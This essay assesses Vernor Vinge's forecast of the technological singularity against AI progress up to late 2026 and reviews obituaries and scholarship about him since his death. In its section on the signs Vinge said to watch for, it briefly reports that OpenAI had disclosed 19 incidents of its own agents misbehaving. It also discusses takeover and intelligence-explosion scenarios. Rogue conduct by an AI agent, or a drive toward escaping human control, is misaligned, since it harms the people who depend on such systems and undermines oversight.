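In his 1998 replies to critics, Vinge tried to explain how the singularity could fail by imagining an essay written in 2050 about why it had obviously been impossible. His best candidate for the reason was "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", the logarithmic limit on software that he later linked to *A Deepness in the Sky*. (Moore's Law is the rule that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years.) As a formula, the Counterpoint is:

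S = k · log₂ H

Here H is the power of the hardware, S is the most that software can do with it, and k is a constant. In June 1993 the world's fastest computer, built by Thinking Machines, ran at about 60 billion operations a second. In late 2025 the fastest was El Capitan, at about 1.8 quintillion, 30 million times as fast. The base-2 logarithms of these speeds are 35.8 and 60.7, so if the best possible software for the 1993 machine could do 100 units of work, the best for El Capitan could do only 169.

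That result depends on the units. If H is in billions of operations a second, the logarithms are 5.9 and 30.8, and the same rule gives a fivefold gain. Vinge said he was not claiming the rule as a true principle, and called it "a bungle" because he had given no way to measure the effectiveness of software.

The lack of a measure makes the rule hard to test on today's AI. Language models learn by predicting text, and their loss measures how badly they predict. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that ten times as much computing cut the loss by only about a tenth. By that measure, returns were as meager as Vinge feared. But over the next six years models went from writing plausible paragraphs to proving famous conjectures, which most people would call a large gain in effectiveness.

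Falling costs are also evidence against the Counterpoint. Epoch AI estimated in "AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology" (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Hardware improves much more slowly than that. Some of the fall may come from thinner profit margins, but much of it must come from better software, which should be the bottleneck if the Counterpoint is right.

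### The Age of Failed Dreams

Vinge worked out the alternatives to the singularity more carefully than many believers in it did. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, he advised programmers not to trust any trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated", or any single grand projection. His own forecast rested on a trend, so the advice applied to it too. He offered four scenarios instead and suggested watching for the symptoms of each.

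One scenario was the singularity, and another was the endless legacy software of *A Deepness in the Sky*. In a third, "The Machines Stop", civilization collapses because everything depends on semiconductors and something disables them all. Vinge thought people had a blind spot for catastrophic risks like this, which are impossible to quantify and come with ever larger rewards. He wanted to encourage hobbyists who could build things without semiconductors, since they might save civilization. In the fourth scenario, governments use computers to enforce the law everywhere.

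Two years later Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, described an "Age of Failed Dreams". In this scenario, projects to exploit more powerful hardware fail so badly that their owners have to abandon them. A bug in a fully automatic air traffic system brings a dozen aircraft to the same point at once. Customers then stop buying better chips because nobody can use them properly, so manufacturers slow down, and Moore's Law fails although physics would still allow progress. Data storage improves for longest, which leaves people with splendid entertainment and enormous databases that no software can interpret. By 2040, elderly nerds in retirement homes are asking where the singularity is.

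He then described three possible courses for the following tens of thousands of years. In a Golden Age, population declines peacefully, everybody becomes prosperous and people live long enough to care about the distant future. In a return to the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, civilization has one "bad afternoon". In the Wheel of Time, which he feared was much more plausible than the Golden Age, disasters knock civilization down again and again. He recommended self-sufficient settlements off the Earth, and thought launch costs would first have to fall at least tenfold.

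The first steps toward the Age of Failed Dreams have not happened. AI companies can't get enough advanced chips, and by October 2026 five American technology companies had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending ("Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out", The Next Web, October 2026). Software also makes good use of enormous collections of text, whereas Vinge described useless databases.

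His mechanism could still operate, since it starts with customer demand rather than physical limits. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2026) argued that the outcome depends on whether demand for computing grows faster than its price falls. If it does, AI may take over the economy. If it doesn't, AI will transform fields such as coding and mathematics but leave most others largely unchanged, and investors will lose most of their money. Quiggin thought the second outcome slightly more plausible, citing signs that spending on AI use had stopped growing, but said nobody could be sure. Chip stocks had lost a quarter of their value over October and November.

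### Signs he said to watch for

In his 1998 replies, Vinge said the best thing to watch was how people built very large programs. If they kept planning every step, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they got results by non-deterministic methods like those of biology, the singularity was probably coming, and in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described as animals. In 2005 he suggested that programming might become an exercise in evolution, embryology, sociology or "training/teaching". He also expected such software to waste far more computing power than even the worst programmers of 2005 did, with no obvious source for the waste.

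This was his best prediction. Engineers now train the most capable systems on examples and reward them for good results, and nobody can say exactly which part of a model produces a given answer. Ten to fifteen years from 1998 is 2008 to 2013, which includes the Toronto group's success. The idea was old, as Vinge acknowledged, but he added the judgment that hardware was becoming good enough for it.

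Vinge was more hopeful about reliability than events have justified so far. He thought the biological approach would be more dependable than engineering for extremely large systems, and noted that people had trusted their lives to animals before, citing Lassie. By October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving, according to Fortune ("OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...", October 2026).

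Another sign was lasting unemployment caused by technology, as opposed to jobs moving between sectors. The evidence is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in "No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...", found that American employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Banque de France (October 2026), in "Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people", found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but saw no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially. The gap among young workers could be the start of what Vinge predicted, or it could close as they find other work, which he did not count as a sign.

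He also said that anyone arguing that economics would limit progress should ask "who (or what)" was getting the returns. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of American national income in the third quarter of 2026, and the year was on track to be the first below half since records began in 1929, according to the International Business Times (December 2026). That fits his concern, but the share had been gradually falling for decades before AI could have had much effect on it.

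He also expected ideas to spread faster, with even radical ones soon becoming commonplace. There is no good measure of this. Researchers are certainly writing more, since submissions to the preprint server arXiv roughly doubled in two years to 40,363 in September 2026. But the moderators complained of thin papers, and more papers may slow the spread of good ideas if nobody has time to find them. Vinge's own idea is a rough test. He wrote in 1993 that the notion of the singularity would loom larger until it was commonplace, and in a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. That took 33 years, however, while he had put the lead time for a new idea at eighteen months.

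Vinge offered the last sign in reply to Sandberg, who had argued in 1998 that a shortage of scientists and engineers would slow any leader down. Vinge said that if the singularity was really developing, the most effective research groups would not suffer crippling shortages.

### How far AI has come

OpenAI's posts about its own research are the most direct evidence on that sign. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company said it had built what it called an automated research intern, which could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aimed to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set the priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to deploy a system.

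On 18 November OpenAI published a second post, *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier", with measurements of where its coding agents do well and badly. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures.

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Work that would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Work that would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

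These are OpenAI's estimates of how often the agents finished without human help. Success in October ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A research group with such agents has much more labor available, but still depends on its people for most of the longer tasks.

It also depends on them to decide what is worth doing. In "TASTE" (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose between pairs of proposals for safety research. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

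In mathematics, AI has surpassed nearly everyone. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve approximately. "The Mathocalypse" (Scott Aaronson, October 2026) reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. In November AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

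These results meet part of Vinge's standard, because they exceed what the best human minds had managed. They fit his claim about unknowability less well, because people can still learn what the machines have found, as Mark Twain could learn about 1997 in Vinge's example. When an Anthropic model refuted two standard assumptions about how hard certain computing problems are, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened its proof for publication.

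AI still trails human professionals on ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. That is a sixteenfold increase in thirteen months, but the agent's work was still worse than the professional's on most projects.

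### Whether progress has sped up

The best support for Vinge's claim about speed is the record of OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures a model's prediction error in the first stage of training. Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed the figures for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. OpenAI had tested its models since GPT-3.5 on the same sample of its own code. From 2022 to early 2026, the logarithm of perplexity, a form of the loss, fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

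On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) proposed a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. gw suggested that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated human research at once and made several larger models in quick succession. If so, the curve bent because the company was catching up, and the rate should fall back. gw did not claim to know this was true, but thought it should be the default explanation.

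Another commenter, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), looked at an index that combines many benchmarks. On that index, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once and then advanced at a steady rate. In a runaway, every speedup should help cause another, and the index doesn't show that yet.

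Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief scientist, published the company's own falling loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He noted that loss leaves out the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR's evaluators saw internal evidence while preparing *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what they had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

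Outside the laboratories, the pace of change has been ordinary. The American economy grew at a 4.3% annual rate in the third quarter of 2026, partly because companies were building data centers, and output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. Finney had expected something like this in the 1998 debate, when he suggested that new ideas would come out of the laboratories far faster than society could absorb them, producing a "social shear" between people rushing ahead and people hanging back.

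Vinge's estimates of how long a hard takeoff would last ranged over the years from a few hours to a few months. In 2008 he still thought a hard takeoff was probable. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* quotes him imagining a research group whose experiment "finally gets things right" and transforms the world in hours. In a September 2005 talk, he said a hard takeoff would have no obvious precursors. With a soft takeoff, people might argue about when it began and ended. The years since 2022 look much more like his soft takeoff, which he hoped for but thought less likely. A sudden jump could still follow, but there would be warning.

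The human era has not ended either. In 2026 US officials were still able to take some of the most capable AI models off the market for several weeks. The Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company restored them on 1 July.

### Other people's dates

In 1993 Vinge quoted Good's forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would be built within the twentieth century. That forecast still had seven years to run, but Vinge's own lower limit of 2005 implied that it would be wrong. No such machine appeared before 2005, and this is the only part of Vinge's forecast that has already proved correct. It is a modest success, though anyone who had believed the enthusiasts of the 1960s would have got it wrong.

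Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, has also kept his dates. Darren Orf (2026), in a Popular Mechanics article reprinted by a Croatian newspaper, reports that in 1999 Kurzweil predicted human-level AI for 2029, and that he expects the singularity, which for him is a merger of people and machines, within 19 years. Kurzweil thus allows about sixteen years between two events that Vinge expected to come close together. If human-level AI arrives in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, Kurzweil will be right, and Vinge will be wrong about the speed and probably the date.

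The people who run AI laboratories now give dates like Vinge's. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind reportedly expected artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. In November his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65%. Both have a commercial interest in the subject but also know more than most people about what is coming.

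Their dates are for machines that match people, whereas Vinge's is for machines that surpass them. If Hassabis is right, the first system to match people will arrive in 2028 or 2029, leaving one to three years for the step to superhuman intelligence. Vinge's forecast may now depend on that step being quick, which Max More doubted in 1998. The step could be shorter than either of them supposed, because AI has become superhuman at proving theorems before it can reliably do a freelancer's job. By the time it matches people at its weakest skills, it may already be far ahead of them at the others.

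Quiggin's *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026) compared superhuman AI to fusion power, which is always said to be twenty years away. Platt had made much the same complaint to Vinge about AI enthusiasts.

### The end of 2030

The forecast will be false if, on 31 December 2030, the best people are still clearly better than any machine, network or amplified human at some important kinds of thinking, and no catastrophe has intervened. It will be true in the strictest sense only if a mind meets Vinge's 2007 definition and surpasses humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". Clients would have to prefer the mind's work on nearly every project in the Remote Labor Index, and laboratories would have to find that it chose research better than their best scientists did. The TASTE results suggest that the second test is harder.

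There is a good chance the evidence will fall between these. AI might by then do mathematics, programming and most laboratory science better than anyone, while people remained better at judging what is worth attempting. Vinge could fairly count this as a success under the 1993 wording, which required only "greater than human intelligence", but not under the 2007 wording. People would also still direct research, which would weaken his claims about speed and the end of the human era more than his claim about the date.

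If the forecast does come true, Vinge's reasons for it will have been partly right. Hardware was the main constraint, as he said, but the comparison with the brain underestimated how much computing was needed. Moravec estimated what it takes to run a mind, and today's systems need far more computing to learn than to run. Epoch AI has estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The Earth Simulator, which exceeded Moravec's estimate for the brain in 2002, would have needed some 18,000 years to perform that many.

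## Obituaries, critics and historians on Vinge since 2024

Vinge died in March 2024, more than six years before his forecast period ended, so nobody writing about him then could be sure whether he had been right. Most of them expected people to remember him for the singularity. They disagreed about whether he had thought of it, named it or only made it famous.

### The notices

David Brin, who in 1998 had classed the singularity with older hopes of rising above the human condition, announced Vinge's death on Facebook. The passages File 770 copied from his tribute describe Vinge as a storyteller. Brin praised his "tales of plausible tomorrows" and counted him a full member of the "Killer B's", a circle of science fiction writers whose surnames mostly begin with B. He also recalled that Vinge often asked what would come next if people succeeded in solving their problems.

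Other writers also began with the fiction. Michael Swanwick wrote in a short post on his blog Flogging Babel, *Vernor Vinge Has Left The Galaxy* (2024), that people should celebrate Vinge chiefly for the novels. Vinge had cited Swanwick's own novel *Vacuum Flowers* in 1993 for its nightmare of an awakening network. In *In Memoriam* (2024), published by SFWA, the science fiction writers' professional association, Cory Doctorow remembers his first signing. Nobody came to his table, while the queue for Vinge, in the next seat, stretched out of the hall. Vinge told him afterwards that he still did events that no one showed up to. The internet entrepreneur Brad Templeton, a friend of Vinge's, titled his tribute *Vernor Vinge, the greatest SF writer, 1944-2024* (2024).

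The other notices were Locus' *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024), Popular Science's *Vernor Vinge, influential sci-fi author who warned of AI 'Singularity,' has died*, a news item in the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, Max More's memoir and Richard Sandomir's New York Times obituary, which Artdaily reprinted.

| Notice | First description of Vinge | Where the singularity came from |
|---|---|---|
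| Artdaily (New York Times) | "a mathematician and prolific science fiction author" | His work with computers |
| Popular Science | "prolific science-fiction writer, professor" | Vinge, as one of the first, adapting a term from physics |
| Locus | "Author and professor of mathematics" | Vinge, in the 1993 essay |
| SFWA | "five-time Hugo Award winning author" | Vinge, who popularized it in 1983 |
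| Encyclopedia of Science Fiction | "master of grand Space Opera and prophet of the Singularity" | Vinge, in the 1993 essay (in its main entry) |
| Flogging Babel | "giant of science fiction" | Von Neumann; Vinge made it a household word |
| Templeton | "the world's greatest science fiction writer" | Vinge, who coined the term |
| More | a writer of "excellent stories" | Vinge explained it first in public, and credited Good |

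Nobody described him as a researcher on machine intelligence, and he never was one. Accounts of his teaching are harder to find. San Diego State University's page of emeritus professors gives only his name, title and dates. A File 770 reader who had taken assembly language from him called him a great teacher.

### Who gets the credit

Sandomir wrote that Vinge's immersion in computers at San Diego State, where he began teaching in 1972, led to his vision of the singularity. No other notice states a technical origin so plainly, but the dates contradict it. Vinge wrote "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee with amplified intelligence, in 1962, and Campbell turned down his story about an amplified human before dying in 1971. Sandomir has better evidence in a 2000 radio interview, in which Vinge said that Moore's Law had partly inspired his prediction. Gordon Moore published his observation in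 1965, too late to have inspired "Bookworm, Run!", but it could easily have persuaded Vinge that superhuman intelligence would arrive by a certain date.

Locus wrote that Vinge introduced the concept in 1993, but he had done so ten years earlier in his Omni column. Swanwick made the opposite mistake by crediting the idea to von Neumann, although Vinge himself had pointed out that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress, not superhuman minds. Templeton's claim that Vinge coined the term is nearly right. Vinge was the first person known to have used it in print for what happens when people create minds greater than their own, though Ulam had used "essential singularity" in a related sense in 1958.

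Some definitions of the singularity are also inaccurate. The SFWA notice describes a point after which humans could not turn back from the decisions of the intelligences they had created, but Vinge's claim was about prediction rather than control. Sandomir, citing Vinge's editor James Frenkel, writes that singularities in the Zones of Thought novels are superintelligent beings. Those beings are called Powers, and a civilization goes through a singularity to become one.

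The obituaries also differ on whether Vinge's forecast came true. The Popular Science obituary says his visions "arguably" came true almost to the exact year, presumably because thirty years from 1993 is 2023, when ChatGPT was widely discussed. Sandomir quoted the same sentence about thirty years and wrote, more accurately, that it had not come true.

Both obituaries treat the singularity as something machines bring about, and omit intelligence amplification, which Vinge had thought the easier route. The Hugo Book Club Blog, a fan site that misstates the subject of his doctorate, does discuss it. Its writer observed that cyborgs in earlier fiction were stronger than people or unsure who they were, whereas Vinge tried from the start to imagine a human who could think better.

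The oddest error is a misquotation on the same blog. It quotes Vinge as writing that the singularity is where "a new reality will reign", a world whose outlines will become clearer as it approaches "modern humanity". In the 1993 essay, a new reality "rules" and looms vaster and vaster over human affairs until the notion becomes a commonplace. The blog's version looks like that passage translated into another language and back. Readers argued instead about the blog's claim that Vinge was never as reactionary as some libertarian fans wanted. A commenter who described himself as a co-founder of the Libertarian Futurist Society called this a smear, and the blog changed "libertarian" to "right-wing".

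The novelist John Scalzi, quoted in the Popular Science obituary, said Vinge's idea was now so common that "it doesn't feel like it has a progenitor". That probably explains many of the slips, since people who pick up an idea from many sources have no reason to learn who had it first.

More's memoir is the only one of these notices that includes much of Vinge's lighter side as a futurist. In the 1997 interview that More reprinted, Vinge pointed out that before the invention of writing almost every insight was, as far as anyone knew, new, while artists now work knowing everything done before them. He thought the first posthumans would regain that early excitement, because Homer, da Vinci and Shakespeare had done nothing that required more than human ability.

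### Vinge's word and Good's idea

Academic writers tend to credit I. J. Good with the argument for an intelligence explosion and Vinge with the word "singularity". The philosopher David Chalmers did so in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), which brought the subject into a philosophy journal. He cites the 1983 column and the 1993 essay but none of Vinge's fiction.

Chalmers used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse.

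1. There will be AI before long, meaning within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, meaning within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, again within decades.

Each step holds only if nothing prevents it, such as a disaster or a decision to stop, and together the steps imply AI++. Vinge's forecast of 2005 to 2030 covers only the first two steps, and Chalmers cited it to show how cautious his own estimate of centuries was. Chalmers wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, or by 2040, but it may well arrive by then.

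He also described a version with a true mathematical singularity. Suppose each machine designs a successor that runs twice as fast and is 10 percent more intelligent, and that the first design takes two years. The next takes one year, the next six months, and the total is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

Infinitely many generations fit into those four years, so intelligence passes every finite level. Chalmers accepted that physics would stop this somewhere.

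Chalmers used "singularity" in what he called its core sense, an intelligence explosion by Good's mechanism. In a footnote he mentioned that Yudkowsky had sorted the field into three schools and put Vinge at the head of the "event horizon" school, which holds that nobody can see past the change. The paper, the best-known philosophical treatment of the singularity, sets that claim aside and uses Vinge's term to discuss Good's idea.

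Fiction complicates the histories that trace the idea from one scientist to another, though. Chalmers noted that John Campbell had written about machines of this kind in his 1932 story "The Last Evolution", 26 years before Good's lecture at IBM. In the story, machines design better machines until the last is a being of pure force. Campbell later, as editor of Analog, told Vinge that nobody could write about a superhuman mind. Fiction also complicates histories that go back to Alan Turing. In a 1951 lecture, Turing said that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip us and that we should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*.

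A defender of the scientific line can answer that only an argument can be usefully refuted. A reader can reject Chalmers's second premise and say why, but Campbell's story has no premises to reject. This is a good reason for philosophers to start from Good, but it doesn't show where Good got the idea. Chalmers's paper also owes something, indirectly, to the fiction. He wrote that an invitation to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit prompted the paper. The summit was run by the institute that Yudkowsky had co-founded after finding his life's work on page 47 of a Vinge collection.

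Fisher and Severini (2025), two scholars of government at Georgetown University, think Vinge's main contribution was to argue that the singularity is inevitable. *Making AI Inevitable* begins its history with the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 drew a "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal production doubled. He later applied the law to thought and expected progress to become a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest. Fisher and Severini consider the Omni column the first published claim that the singularity was inevitable, and they find three mechanisms for it in the 1993 essay: accelerating technology, an intelligence explosion, and a competition in which people stop at nothing to be first. They suggest calling the third a "competition explosion" and adding it to the explosions of speed and intelligence that Chalmers had described. They find the same pattern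 in later arguments about transformative AI, including those of people who avoid the word "singularity".

This may be the strongest case for Vinge as an original thinker, and it supports the claim for his fiction as much as the claim for his science. Fisher and Severini wrote that competition was new to Vinge's argument in 1993. It was new to his essays, but the officials at the end of "Bookworm, Run!", a story he wrote in high school, already reason that way.

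Vinge acknowledged in 1993 that the singularity might never happen, so Fisher and Severini were less fair in making him their example of a "strong" believer, who considers it certain. They contrasted him with Bostrom, who considers it likely if present trends continue and superintelligence is possible.

Shorter histories in technical papers are less accurate. The Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh was careful in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), where he wrote only that "many credit" Vinge. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) says that people take von Neumann's remark to have coined the term, and it gives Good's first names as John Irving instead of Irving John. *The Singularity Warfare* (2025), a paper on military theory, dates the 1993 essay to 1983. It also says Vinge expected Asimov's Laws of Robotics to become an indispensable ethical framework, when he had argued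 that competition would defeat any such rules.

### The end of the world, again

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, gave the fullest academic version of the religious reading. Early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers felt alien in the present world, longed for a heavenly new one and expected purified bodies to live in it. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) found all three features in popular books on robotics and AI, now backed by the authority of science. He later added that almost all of these popular authors reject the God of the Bible. When a documentary maker asked Kurzweil whether God exists, he replied, "Not yet." Geraci's main cases are Moravec and Kurzweil, who both hoped to move human minds into machines, and they fit his account well.

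Augsburg University's *Geraci Introduction and Ch. 1*, a study guide to Geraci's book on the subject, also quotes his claim that science fiction carries "a camouflaged sacred" into technological research. Vinge, a novelist who spoke to NASA engineers about the end of the human era and finished with a line about God, is a fair example. But believers in an apocalypse expect to come out well, and Vinge promised no one a good outcome. His worst case was worse than extinction, and even in his best case a person who lived forever would slowly stop being the same person. He also said in 1998 that some inner need probably drew him to the subject, an admission believers seldom make.

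*The End Is A.I*, a Popular Science article from about ten years ago, is harsher. It treats belief in the singularity as faith and compares Vinge citing a Greg Bear story to a prophet quoting scripture. This misdescribes the citation, because Vinge uses the story to illustrate his essay, not to support its forecast.

The essay is sharper on the novels. It points out that science fiction writers tend to skip the moment when the machine wakes up. Vinge covers the Mailman's origin in a few paragraphs of the last scene, the computers in *Colossus* wake during an exchange nobody overhears, and Skynet in *The Terminator* "got smart". Nobody can yet say exactly how a language model acquires its abilities, either. The essay's main evidence against general AI was that engineers were only building better specialized systems, such as IBM's Watson, which did well on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but couldn't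 play chess or drive a car. That evidence has dated badly, since a single model now writes poetry, programs and mathematical proofs.

The most influential reading since 2024 is political. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the drive to build artificial general intelligence comes from the Anglo-American eugenics tradition through seven overlapping ideologies. Their initials make "TESCREAL": transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism (Yudkowsky's community), effective altruism (a movement to do good by evidence and calculation) and longtermism (the view that the far future matters enormously). *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's institute DAIR, presents their paper as an answer to how this kind of AI became the field's dominant goal. *Whose Safety?* (2026) takes the thesis further, arguing that the humanity that people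 with these ideologies want to save has never really included Black and marginalized people.

This history barely mentions Vinge by name. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, which summarizes the paper, names Kurzweil and Yudkowsky as the singularitarians. Vinge's connection is through his readers, since the Extropians admired him and Yudkowsky took the idea of the singularity from him. His essay does bear on the charge, because it ranked minds on a single ladder, from animals through people to something higher, and Gebru and Torres object to that way of thinking about intelligence. But in 1993 he also worried about a "sinister elite" of amplified people, and *A Deepness in the Sky* is partly about what happens when somebody values people only for what their brains can do.

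The best reply was Ozy Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, in the magazine Asterisk. Brennan conceded that the label helps outsiders see premises that people in Silicon Valley take for granted. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it will cause deaths, yet both assume that human minds aren't special and that the future will get strange soon. Brennan compared them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant. But shared premises don't make one ideology, and plenty of people accept one of the seven beliefs without the others. An effective altruist may worry about AI and have no interest in transhumanism. Vinge himself wrote about superhuman minds for decades but made no arrangements to be frozen after death.

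Adam Becker, a science journalist trained in astrophysics, covered some of the same people in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He argued that technology billionaires' plans for superintelligence and space colonies offer salvation with very little science behind it. This is a fair description of some of Vinge's admirers, but it fits Vinge less well, since he spent much of the 2000s publicly exploring how the singularity might fail to happen.

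### Stories and machines together

A third group of scholars considers science and fiction together. In *Singularities* (2013), Joshua Raulerson reads recent science fiction and transhumanist nonfiction as parts of one culture. Stephen Cave, Kanta Dihal and Sarah Dillon, who edited *AI Narratives* (2020), argue more generally that stories are the background against which people develop and judge AI.

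Templeton's tribute gives good evidence that Vinge's fiction influenced engineers. He wrote that the leaders of Google's Glass project gave copies of *Rainbows End* to their team. He took Vinge to Google to meet them and to ride in a self-driving car, which the novel also has, and said the engineers were excited to meet the man who had inspired them. This is stronger evidence than the usual remark that a novel was prophetic, because it describes what people on a specific project did with the book. It doesn't show what they would have built without it, and companies had been working on head-mounted displays for decades.

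In *Vico's Singularity*, written for Programmable Mutter some weeks after Vinge's death, the political scientist Henry Farrell traced both sides of the present quarrel over AI to the 1993 essay. He described "Vinge's Fork", which divides people who fear that uncontrollable AI will crush human civilization from those who expect AI-augmented humanity to spread through the cosmos. That division exists, and both outcomes are in the essay, but Vinge instead distinguished between two routes to the singularity, AI and intelligence amplification, and thought that either could end well or terribly.

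Farrell then turned to an older question, whether people can understand what they have collectively made. He contrasted the eighteenth-century philosopher Giambattista Vico, who held that we can, with Kafka, whose characters never find out why the system has condemned them. AI rationalists are on Vico's side, because they assume a superhuman mind would still reason toward goals we could grasp. Farrell put the philosopher Nick Land, who celebrates capitalism as an inhuman force, on Kafka's side, along with the "effective accelerationists" who followed Land. Vinge's claim that the future would be as incomprehensible to us as human affairs are to a goldfish also belongs with Kafka. Farrell thinks both camps are wrong, because AI has no will of its own and is no dark god. He thinks we will live with it as we live with markets and bureaucracies, without fully understanding any of them.

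He also found a source that the histories of Vinge have missed. In 1975 the writer Jerry Pournelle described in the science fiction magazine Galaxy a lecture by Stephen Hawking he had attended with Larry Niven. Pournelle understood Hawking to be saying that anything might come out of a singularity, and went home feeling that the rational universe was crumbling. His essay thus linked the singularity of physics with the end of prediction eight years before Vinge's Omni column. Nobody has shown that Vinge read the essay. If he did, even his comparison with a black hole came to him partly through science fiction.

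The weakness of this third view is that it can fit any evidence, since a scholar who looks for mixture will find it everywhere. It explains something only where the order of events is known, as with the Glass team and their copies of the novel.

### "Past the event horizon"

Fisher and Severini say that the singularitarian movement went out of fashion, and that some of its heirs dropped the vocabulary because it sounded mystical. The heads of AI companies have since brought it back. On 23 February 2025 Elon Musk wrote, "We are on the event horizon of the singularity." That June, Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in an essay called "The Gentle Singularity" that we were past the event horizon and that "the takeoff has started." In January 2026 Musk posted that we had entered the singularity.

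Sergiu Klainerman, a mathematician who has spent years proving that black holes are stable, took up these remarks in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (October 2026). He read the event horizon as a point of no return, which for AI would mean a system that goes on improving itself without human help. He doubted that anyone had reached it. Programs such as AlphaEvolve can improve some of the machinery they run on, but people still set the objectives. He compared the problem to making life in a laboratory, where chemists have produced many of the parts but still can't get them to sustain one another.

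The comparison illustrates well the difference between parts and a working whole. But a half-automated laboratory already works, with people doing what the machines can't yet do, while a half-made cell does nothing. Klainerman also expected new ideas to keep coming from humans, which is harder to maintain since the AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which used a new construction.

He is less reliable on history. He called Vinge's 1983 column the "true origin" of the warning that AI could cause human extinction, but Good had told an IBM audience in 1958 that the result might be extermination.

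Altman and Musk don't use "singularity" quite as Vinge did. For Vinge it began with the creation of a greater-than-human intelligence. Altman wrote that humanity was close to building one, so in his usage the singularity starts before such an intelligence exists. Vinge also thought nobody could describe the world afterwards, whereas Altman expected systems that could produce new insights in 2026 and perhaps useful robots in 2027, and thought people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes.

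The image of a black hole fits Altman's point that life still felt surprisingly normal although the change could no longer be undone. A traveler who falls into a very large black hole notices nothing special on crossing the horizon but can never come back. Vinge had used the image to describe the view from outside, because nobody there can see past the horizon.

Altman and Vinge are closer on speed, since Altman was describing roughly the soft takeoff that Vinge had hoped for. Altman also runs a company that raises enormous sums on the expectation of a takeoff, so it is in his interest to say that one has started and is gentle. Neither he nor Musk has to say which meaning of "singularity" he intends, and Fisher and Severini report that Sandberg had counted nine by 2013.

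### What nobody has written

There seems to be no scholarly biography of Vinge and no public archive of his papers. Historians depend on interviews, most of which he gave decades after the events, and on the forewords to his stories. The accounts of Campbell's refusal and the 1982 panel both come from these sources.

Some material must still exist. Templeton worked with Vinge on a hypertext edition of *A Fire Upon the Deep* that includes all the notes Vinge made while writing it, the closest thing to working papers available to readers. Frenkel edited nearly everything Vinge published from 1981 on. John Carroll, his colleague at San Diego State, is Vinge's executor. One of them may know whether Vinge kept his letters from Analog and when he first read I. J. Good.
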